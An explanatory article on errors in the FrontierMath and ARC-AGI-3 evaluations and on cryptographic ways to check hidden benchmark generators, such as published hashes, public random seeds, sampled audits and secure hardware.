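When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it said that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for mistakes, ambiguity and difficulty. It also offered bounties for errors and sent a random sample of problems for a second review, which found errors in about one in 20 of them. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that its original estimate of the error rate had been 7% and that it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems.

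Tests of stronger models then began to reveal faults. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4, Epoch AI discovered that correct solutions to two problems had been marked wrong. GPT-5.2 Pro had solved both, and the correction raised its score by about four percentage points. It also raised the scores of four other models or settings.

In 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the whole set with the help of AI. On May 11, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. It promised new scores after a thorough human review. The corrected version came out on June 12, with the changes that Epoch AI lists in its changelog:

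| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

If the early problems were as faulty as the rest, the second reviewers had caught only about one error in eight. One likely reason is that a reviewer who reads the author's solution can repeat its mistake, whereas a model that solves the problem from scratch may reach a different answer.

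Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Epoch AI's announcements don't break them down by type, but in 2025 the organization had named three kinds of error, which were fatally ambiguous questions, wrong official answers, and faults in the scripts that compare a model's answer with the official one. A script might, for example, reject a correct formula because the model wrote it in another form.

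### How scores and rankings moved

According to Epoch AI, all scores rose but the ranking of models stayed similar. This would be expected if the errors mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong, and strong models lost more points as a result without changing their order.

The size of the effect is harder to establish. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied that compiles scores from several sources, puts GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score at about 35% before the correction and 72.5% after it. It attributes most of the increase to the corrected problems.

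The corrections could explain nearly all of the increase, but only on generous assumptions. A score of 35% on the 48 private problems is 17 correct answers. Removing seven faulty problems that the model had failed would raise the score to 17 of 41, or 41%. Crediting the model with all 12 corrected problems as well would raise it to 29 of 41, or 71%. A model that solves about 72% of Tier 4 would more probably have solved nine of the 12, for a score of 63%. The two runs were months apart, so chance or a change in settings may account for the rest.

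The errors also distorted conclusions about what AI could not do. In October 2025, Epoch AI combined 127 runs of various models and found that 125 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 43%, had never been solved. It estimated that the models of the time could not solve more than 70% of the problems, even with unlimited attempts. To be cautious, it assumed 10% of the problems were faulty, which left about 20% that were probably too hard. The audit later found errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3. The matching percentages don't prove that the unsolved problems were the faulty ones, and Epoch AI hasn't published how many were both. But many of the "unsolved" problems probably had no answer that the script would accept.

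The comparisons between problems whose answers OpenAI had and problems held out from it also used the faulty version. If the shared Tier 4 problems contained more errors, that could explain why OpenAI's models did worse on them.

Wrong official answers can help reveal leaks. A model that reasons correctly is unlikely to produce one, especially when it is a large whole number. Epoch AI could count how often OpenAI's older models gave the wrong official answer on problems whose answers OpenAI had, and compare this with the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3. Matches caused by reasoning mistakes should be about equally common in both groups, so a clear excess in the first would suggest memorisation.

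### Would openness have exposed the errors sooner?

Epoch AI kept the problems confidential, so few people read any given one. Publishing them would probably have exposed some of their errors. Hundreds of mathematicians could have tried problems in their own fields, and any developer whose model was marked wrong could have questioned the official answer.

Access alone was not enough to expose the errors, however. OpenAI had the questions and answers to 237 of the private problems in Tiers 1–3, and wrong answers there lowered its own models' scores, yet most of the errors lasted until 2026. SWE-bench Verified was fully public, and its makers still took 18 months to report serious flaws in at least a sixth of it. Faults in an expert-level test survive mainly because checking the problems is slow, and AI models have only recently become good enough to speed this up.

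Epoch AI could measure the benefit of openness by publishing how many of FrontierMath's 12 public problems it had to correct. If these problems were as faulty as the rest, about five would have needed correction. If only one did, the probability of so low a count arising by chance would be about 1 in 70, though Epoch AI may have chosen its samples with extra care.

Even if publication had exposed every error within months, it would also have put the problems into training data. Epoch AI's test would then have measured little, even with an accurate answer key.

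### One bug in a generator

Each error in FrontierMath affected one problem. In a generator, a single bug can affect a whole task family.

Suppose the routine that checks whether a seating puzzle has only one solution misreads the clue "X sits somewhere to the left of Y" as "X sits directly to the left of Y". The generator has drawn the order Cara, Alex, Dana, Ben, and two clues are left:

- Cara sits somewhere to the left of Alex.
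- Dana sits in seat 3.

Three orders fit the clues: Cara, Alex, Dana, Ben; Cara, Ben, Dana, Alex; and Ben, Cara, Dana, Alex. The faulty routine finds only the first, because it requires Cara and Alex to sit next to each other, so the evaluator marks a model wrong if it gives either of the other two. The same can happen in any puzzle with that kind of clue, whatever the seed.

The effect on the score depends on how common the family is. If a family makes up 10% of the test and all its stored answers are wrong, then a model that solves every problem correctly gets

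0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%

If each puzzle in the family instead has three valid solutions and the evaluator accepts only one, a perfect solver will pick the accepted one about a third of the time and score about 93%.

With 12,000 puzzles instead of 120, the evaluator would measure the 90% far more precisely, but the figure would be just as wrong and look more trustworthy. By contrast, in a hand-made test of 120 tasks, one wrong answer in the key lowers a perfect solver's score by less than a percentage point.

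A bug can also reverse a ranking. A weaker model that solves 95% of the sound problems but makes the same mistake as the answer routine would score 0.95 × 90% + 10%, or 95.5%, and beat the perfect solver's 90%. FrontierMath's rankings held up partly because its errors were scattered over hundreds of problems by dozens of authors. A generator's errors can all concern the same skill and so favour one model over another.

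The evaluator has a good chance of noticing a family in which every strong model scores zero. It can then fix the code once and regenerate the test, whereas Epoch AI had to correct 135 problems. But outsiders given only the overall score would see several leading models stuck at 90% and might conclude that the models had reached the limit of their ability. Withholding separate scores for each family makes the families harder to guess, but it also hides the clearest sign of a bug from outsiders.

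Every correction also makes past scores hard to compare with new ones. If only a stored answer was wrong, the evaluator can regrade the old responses. If the question was ambiguous, older models have to answer the new wording, and their developers may have withdrawn them by then.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol dispute

Outsiders can sometimes find a serious problem with a hidden test by examining the parts that are public. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. ARC Prize's published analysis of how the earlier GPT-5.5 failed prompted OpenAI to look at Sol's attempts.

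OpenAI found two causes in the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, Sol scored 38.3% and needed about a sixth as many output tokens.

The reports often put 7.8% next to 38.3%, but the two scores come from different games.

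| Score | Reported by | Games | Harness | Can outsiders rerun it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | ARC Prize | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | No |
| 13.3% | OpenAI | Public | ARC Prize's | Yes |
| 38.3% | OpenAI | Public | OpenAI's, with both changes | Yes, by rebuilding the harness |

The fair comparison is between 13.3% and 38.3%, which is almost three times as high. The Decoder reported that the new score beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned that score on the semi-private games. If the changes had also multiplied Sol's semi-private score by 2.9, Sol would have scored about 22% on those games, still behind Opus 5. This estimate is rough because the changes may help more on some games than on others.

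ARC Prize replied that its official scores used a standard setup, without provider-specific features, to keep the comparison fair. OpenAI argued that a standard setup can itself be unfair. According to The Decoder, the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface for OpenAI's model that lacked features already available for Claude.

François Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that were "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contained knowledge of its format. He considered general API settings fair if the provider offered them to all its customers and had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but thought this acceptable if the evaluator clearly reports the settings and costs. ARC Prize later began reporting both kinds of score.

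Chollet's rule is sensible, though it leaves readers with one number for how models compare when they all have the same simple tools and another for how well each performs with the tools its customers use.

OpenAI could diagnose the problem because ARC Prize had published the harness code, 25 games and recordings of play. It could also use records of people playing the games to estimate that the average human tester would have scored 48%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the writer Alberto put the human score above 90%, and anyone can use the public records to investigate the disagreement. If ARC Prize had hidden the harness too, people could have mistaken a fault in the setup for a weakness in the model.

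An evaluator with a hidden generator can publish its harness in the same way. But that would not expose a wrong reference answer in a hidden task family, because the harness would run without error and mark the correct solution wrong.

### Who can challenge a score

Some developers have a better chance than others of finding such faults. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* explains that most developers have seen only FrontierMath's 12 public samples. OpenAI, which funded the test, has far more. It can therefore look up many of the problems its model failed and dispute the official answers, while Google and Anthropic have to wait for Epoch AI to notice the faults. If only the faults reported by the sponsor were corrected, the sponsor's scores would rise most, even if every correction were right.

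Outsiders also could not settle the dispute over o3-mini. A reader commenting on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* complained that Epoch AI's score of 11% was only about a third of OpenAI's. If the test had been public, the reader could have run the model on it and ruled out at least some explanations for the gap.

Secrecy also makes evaluators' conflicts of interest more important, because readers have to take more of their claims on trust. Evaluators usually depend on AI companies for early access, computing credits or money. The nonprofit METR (2026) got access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and to a version of the model called "railfree" for its evaluation. In return, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR disclosed this at the top, but readers can't know whether the approval process changed the report.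 Epoch AI also disclosed that its 32 runs of GPT-5 used credits from OpenAI.

ARC Prize reduces the risk by requiring staff and board members to declare shares, advisory roles and job prospects at companies whose models it tests, and to stay out of decisions about those companies. But evaluators can have a conflict of interest without any tie to a company. A test attracts more attention when the best models fail it, so an evaluator has less reason to search for errors that keep scores low. Epoch AI nevertheless searched for such errors, and published a result that made its test look much easier.

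Small research groups have the least power to challenge a score. A student can test a small model on a hundred puzzles from a public generator for almost nothing. If the generator is hidden, the student has to persuade the evaluator to run the test, and evaluators give priority to famous models. ARC Prize tells developers it can't test every system they propose. It offers up to $2,500 towards the cost of verifying an outside system, but only if that system has a new high score.

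Openness would not remove the cost of running large models. Alberto reports that the full test of GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort cost close to $20,000. A small group could use fewer games or a cheaper setting, but would then struggle to tell whether a different score meant the original was wrong.

### Reproducible but uninformative

Supporters of secrecy reply that an open test is reproducible but uninformative once models have trained on it. As an extreme example, anyone can run the program that replays human moves on ARC-AGI-3's public games and get the same perfect score. SWE-bench Verified is a more realistic example, since its scores remained easy to reproduce after models had learned some of the fixes.

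A score can be reproducible and still misleading, which is a good argument against relying on reruns. If two laboratories give a contaminated test to the same model and both get 90%, they have confirmed only that the model gets 90% on that test. A hidden test that nobody can rerun may be better evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar problems.

It is a weaker argument against letting outsiders look for errors, because a hidden test can be uninformative too. Contamination usually makes a model look better than it is, and faulty reference answers usually make it look worse. Even if no answers had leaked, someone relying on FrontierMath in early 2026 would have underestimated how close AI was to doing research mathematics.

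## Can a hidden generator be checked without being published?

An evaluator can let outsiders check much of a hidden generator without giving developers time to train on it. For example, it can publish the code but keep the seed secret, release the code after the test, show the code to an auditor, or run it on hardware that neither side can look inside. All of these methods still require trusting somebody. Publishing the code with a secret seed is the easiest for outsiders to check, but it doesn't hide the task families.

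### The seed as a key

Cryptographers have long faced a similar problem. In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key far more easily than a whole system, and if the design is public, other experts can look for its weaknesses.

An evaluator following Kerckhoffs's principle would publish the generator's code and settings and keep only the seed secret. If the seed leaked, the evaluator would draw another.

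However, the seed has to be long. Many programs use 32-bit seeds, which can take about 4.3 billion values. At BeyondBench's reported speed of 10,000 problems per second, one processor core could generate the first puzzle for every such seed in five days, and 100 cores could do it in just over an hour. A developer who saw the first puzzle arrive through its API could look up the matching seed and generate the remaining puzzles and their answers while the test was still running. A random 128-bit seed makes this search infeasible.

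Even if the key is perfect, anyone who studies a generator learns what to practise, whereas studying a good cipher doesn't let anyone read the messages. In BeyondBench's training experiment, such practice raised a small model's score by 21 points. A test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems therefore has to keep its task families secret as well as its key.

*VeRA* (2026), a paper on turning existing test questions into programs that produce variants, likewise advises evaluators to hold out whole families if they want to test new kinds of computation.

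New draws still help expose memorisation. VeRA tested 16 models on fresh variants of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and MiniMax M2's score fell by 29 points, twice the average drop.

### Public code with a private seed

The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* comes close to following Kerckhoffs's principle. Its 41 task families, which range from calculating fault currents to scheduling power plants, are all public. To make a private case, the generator redraws the numbers in a public one and accepts the result only if it passes three checks:

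- The reference solver can still solve the case.
- The scoring program confirms that the solution breaks no physical or operating limits.
- No small change to the solution earns a higher score.

If a case fails, the generator redraws it by a fixed rule, so the same seed always leads to the same final cases.

Sergei Trashchenkov, who built the benchmark, tested this procedure by drawing eight variants of each family. All 328 were solvable. In 40 families the eight variants were all different, but the family about locating a fault in a network produced only four different cases, because it has few locations to choose from. Anyone can repeat this check with the published code.

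For official runs, the operator publishes only summary results and withholds the individual submissions, scores and logs. While the seed is secret, outsiders have to trust that the operator ran the published code and did not pick a convenient seed. If the operator discloses the seed afterwards, outsiders can regenerate the cases, but the next round then needs a new seed.

The private seed protects the individual cases but not the families they belong to. In a trial in June 2026, three AI agents did at least as well on the private cases as on the public ones. Trashchenkov points out that if the agents had memorised the public cases, they would have done better on those. But an agent trained on the generator's output would also do equally well on both. Such training is unlikely for a new test but will become a real possibility as the test ages.

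Publishing the code also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its errors. In one private case, all three agents correctly named the same faulty section of a network, but the scoring program marked them wrong because it had miscounted by one position when working out which sensors would detect the fault. The benchmark's checks missed this error because the reference solver used the same function as the scoring program.

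Trashchenkov now recommends inspecting any task that every agent fails in the same way. Shared failure is weaker evidence of a faulty task on harder tests, where strong agents often fail together because the tasks are difficult.

### Publishing a hash first and the code later

An evaluator who wants to hide the task families during a test can release the generator's code afterwards. Two recent proposals supply most of the necessary steps. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes fixing the generator, the model and the scoring rules, then letting a future public value, such as a lottery result, determine the test inputs. In this scheme, both sides have the generator from the start. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a regular exam in which the organisers keep even the types of task secret, freeze all entries before the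 test and release everything afterwards. The paper reports no trial.

For a hidden generator, the combined protocol would have five steps:

1. The evaluator publishes a cryptographic hash of the generator.
2. The developer freezes the model.
3. A public random source determines the seed.
4. The evaluator runs the test and publishes the score.
5. The evaluator retires the generator and releases its code.

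A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make two files with the same hash.

Suppose an evaluator has a generator with 40 families, including the seating puzzle. It puts the code, the settings, the scoring program and the rule for deriving the seed into one archive, and publishes the archive's hash before the test. The archive also includes a long random string, so that a developer who guesses the other contents can't confirm the guess by hashing it. Once the archive is released, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. A match proves that the evaluator settled the code before the test, but not that the puzzles are any good. The evaluator also has to announce beforehand which hash belongs to which test. Otherwise, it could publish hashes of several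 generators and later release only the one whose results it liked.

Freezing the model stops the developer from adjusting it once the test begins. If the evaluator holds a copy of the model's weights (the numbers set during training), it can publish a hash of the weights too. With a closed model, the developer can only promise not to change the version behind its API. Cruz and Aji suggest sending a few questions twice to catch unstable behaviour, but they acknowledge that a version promise gives evaluators no way to detect undisclosed tools or a hidden switch to another model. They would list results from closed models separately, with a lower level of assurance.

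The public random source keeps the evaluator from choosing the seed. Without it, an evaluator could try 20 seeds in private and report only the highest score, which could raise a model's score on 120 puzzles by about 8.5 points. A developer could gain as much by picking the best of 20 equally good versions of a model.

One possible source is the US standards agency NIST, which publishes 512 random bits every minute. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) explains that an evaluator can combine several sources so that the result is random if at least one of them is. This also requires that nobody can adjust the other sources after seeing the random one. Couteau and colleagues suggest lotteries because anyone able to rig one would have a more profitable use for the skill. The evaluator must name the source and the exact draw in advance, and the draw must take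 place after the hash is public and the model is frozen.

If the generator's code is already public, a public seed would give away the whole test at once. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing a secret number, publishing its hash, and later computing

seed = hash(secret number, public random value)

Outsiders can't work out the seed until the evaluator reveals the secret number, and the evaluator can't control the seed because the public value is set last.

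Outsiders cannot check the score when the evaluator first publishes it. The evaluator can publish a hash of all the questions and answers the same day, so that nobody can change the record later without being detected. Once the evaluator releases the generator's code, anyone can regenerate the puzzles and regrade the recorded answers. To confirm that the answers came from the model, they have to rerun it, which for a closed model requires the developer to keep the old version available.

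Couteau and colleagues analyse a way to make such reruns much cheaper. By their formula, a test needs about 11,800 puzzles to estimate one score to within 1.25 percentage points with 95% confidence. The developer runs all of them and publishes whether the model got each one right. An auditor then reruns 60 puzzles chosen at random. If the developer has overstated the score by five points, at least 5% of its published marks are false, and the chance that the auditor misses all of them is

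0.95^60 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6%

The auditor has to choose the 60 puzzles after the developer publishes its marks, or the developer could falsify only the marks for the other puzzles. The calculation also assumes that the model gives the same answer to a puzzle each time. A model whose answers vary from run to run would cause false alarms, so the auditor would have to tolerate some mismatches and check more puzzles.

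Releasing the code lets outsiders look for errors and judge whether the families were as unfamiliar as the evaluator claimed. Cruz and Aji would release everything two to four weeks after the results, which would limit how long people rely on faulty scores. FrontierMath's errors lasted 19 months. But an evaluator who wants to reuse a generator for a year has to postpone the release, and any errors may last until then.

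### Opening part of the generator

An evaluator can also have part of a generator checked while keeping the rest in use. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) shows how an auditor could do this with a random sample of questions. The evaluator first gives the auditor a hash of every question, so the evaluator can't repair faulty ones after learning which the auditor picked. If fewer than 95% of a test's questions are sound, the chance that 100 random ones all pass is below 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

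In that scheme, the public has to trust that the auditor picked at random. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) replaces the auditor's choice with a public network that produces a random value every three seconds. The evaluator registers its hashes with several independent servers, and a value the network produces a few seconds later determines which items the evaluator must open. Anyone can check the selection afterwards. The result is trustworthy if at least one of the required servers is honest and too few members of the random network collude to control it. The method takes little computing time; a laptop prepared hashes for 100,000 items in a fifth of a second.

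Checking a random sample of a generator's puzzles is a good way to find widespread bugs, but it also reveals what kinds of puzzles the generator makes. If a bug affects 10% of the puzzles, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one faulty puzzle. But if the generator has 40 equally common puzzle families, the same sample would reveal about 29 of them.

It would be better to hash each family's code separately and let the random value choose whole families. Suppose four of the 40 families contain bugs and the evaluator opens ten. The probability that at least one faulty family is among them is

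1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.70

The evaluator then has to replace only the ten opened families, and the other 30 stay hidden. However, there is a 30% chance that the audit misses all four faulty families.

A dishonest evaluator could raise its chance of hiding the faults from 30% to 83% by registering the same families five times with small changes and showing only the best result. Each registration would produce a different random selection. Karamuk and colleagues counter this by having the auditor and the evaluator agree on a name for the audit in advance. An honest server accepts only one set of hashes under that name. The auditor also asks the servers what they registered, so an evaluator that abandons an unwelcome selection fails the audit. The audit still can't show that the evaluator registered every family it uses in the test.

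An auditor who has the full code can read every family, draw thousands of puzzles and write a separate solver for each family. Separate solvers matter because the Power Systems bug went undetected when the scoring program and the solver shared a function. But the public learns only the auditor's verdict, and the auditor becomes one more person who could leak the code.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes sharing the checking among a community of reviewers whose influence depends on their reputation. The verdict then depends less on any one reviewer, but more people see the hidden tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's academic panel is a lighter form of outside review.

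### Keeping the questions from the developer

None of these checks stops a developer from seeing the puzzles when the evaluator tests a model through an API, where the main protection is a promise of zero data retention. If the evaluator runs the model offline on its own machines, as ARC Prize does in its contest, the developer sees only a score. This is easy with open models, but companies guard the weights of their best models closely. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no case in which an outside evaluator received an unencrypted copy of such weights to protect a test.

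Secure hardware could solve this problem. In a secure enclave, a chip encrypts everything the program holds in memory, so even the company running the machine can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running. The developer and the evaluator check this hash, then send the encrypted model and questions to the enclave. The model answers the questions there, and only the agreed results leave the enclave.

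Secure multi-party computation is a purely cryptographic alternative. The two sides' computers exchange scrambled messages and calculate the model's answers together, without revealing the model or the questions. Rajore and colleagues compared the two methods with an ordinary run by a trusted third party. The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B, a small open model, on a test with 5,153 questions.

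| Method | Time per question | Data transferred for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.0530 seconds | 25.5 GB |
| Secure hardware | 0.0535 seconds | 25.5 GB |
| Multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | about 199,000 GB |

Secure hardware added about 1% to the running time. Multi-party computation took about 230 times as long, which would lengthen the test from under five minutes to nearly 18 hours. These timings are for samples of 100 tokens, and a reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens about one puzzle, so multi-party computation is probably impractical for testing the leading models. It also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, and its fastest versions assume that both follow the protocol.

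In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported what they believe is the first use of secure hardware to test one organisation's proprietary model on another's private questions. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single NVIDIA chip, using safety prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had ever processed. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encrypted the prompts and assessed the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. An earlier pilot, with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024, used only the old model GPT-2 and five rows of test data.

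Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%. The legal agreements and code reviews were a bigger obstacle. Each side has to approve the other's code, because a program inside the enclave could otherwise copy the secrets out. Google found it too difficult to rebuild its software entirely from open components, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect.

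The trial also relied heavily on Google, which was not supposed to see the prompts. Google supplied the model and the cloud machine, and its services verified the signed hash. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Google for verification requires more trust in the company. Using another company's cloud and an independent verification service would make the result more convincing. Evaluators would still have to trust the chip makers, and the largest models would need many linked machines, which the trial did not attempt.

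An evaluator could run a hidden generator in the same way. The enclave would check the generator's code against the published hash, take the seed from the public source, make the puzzles and score the answers. It would then sign a statement identifying the code and model that produced the score. This would be strong evidence of an honest run, but someone would still have to audit the code for errors.

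### Comparing the methods

| Method | What stays hidden from the developer | What outsiders can verify | Whom they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code, private seed | Instances, until the test | The code at any time, and the instances once the seed is public | The operator, until it reveals the seed |
| Hash first, code later | Families, until the test or the release | The code, seed and scoring, after the release | The evaluator until then, and the developer of a closed model |
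| Opening random families | The unopened families, until the test | The opened families and the fairness of the selection | The evaluator for the other families, and at least one server |
| Outside auditor | Families, until the test | Only the auditor's verdict | The auditor |
| Offline run by the evaluator | Families and instances | Nothing without a later release | The evaluator, with both the weights and the score |
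| Secure hardware | Families and instances | Which code and model produced the score | The chip makers and whoever verifies the signed hash |
| Multi-party computation | Families and instances | Nothing without further proofs | Both sides, to follow the protocol |

The table entries that give the test as the limit apply when the evaluator uses the developer's API. After such a test, the developer has seen examples from most of the families, whatever the evaluator does with the code.

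The methods work well together. Publishing a hash takes almost no effort, and every evaluator with a hidden generator could start now. An auditor can look for errors before the first test, when they are easiest to correct. Secure hardware is worth the extra effort mainly for closed models and for task families the evaluator wants to reuse.

### The cost of new families

Retiring a generator after every round takes a lot of time and work. Cruz and Aji's timetable for a small pilot of five to ten tasks runs 13–18 weeks: four to six to collect tasks, four to select and seal them, four to six for developers to submit models, and one or two for the test itself. Task writers normally could not enter models in the same round, and they would have to keep their work secret for an event with no track record. Cruz and Aji suggest rewarding them with public credit and prizes.

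Replacing generator families would add to this work. If a specialist needed two weeks to devise, program and check one family, replacing all 40 would take 80 weeks of work per round, and replacing ten would take 20 weeks.

Replacing only some of the families leaves the rest in use for longer. If the evaluator opens and replaces ten random families after each round, about 32% of the original 40 will still be in the test after four rounds, and developers will have seen examples of them four times. Retiring the oldest families first would avoid this, but the evaluator would know in advance which families outsiders would inspect, and could correct those and neglect the others.

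AI agents can already write hundreds of task families, which could make old families much easier to replace. But a developer can ask similar agents for practice problems and may get some of the same families. The evaluator would still need people to pick out the families that are really new and check that their answers are right.
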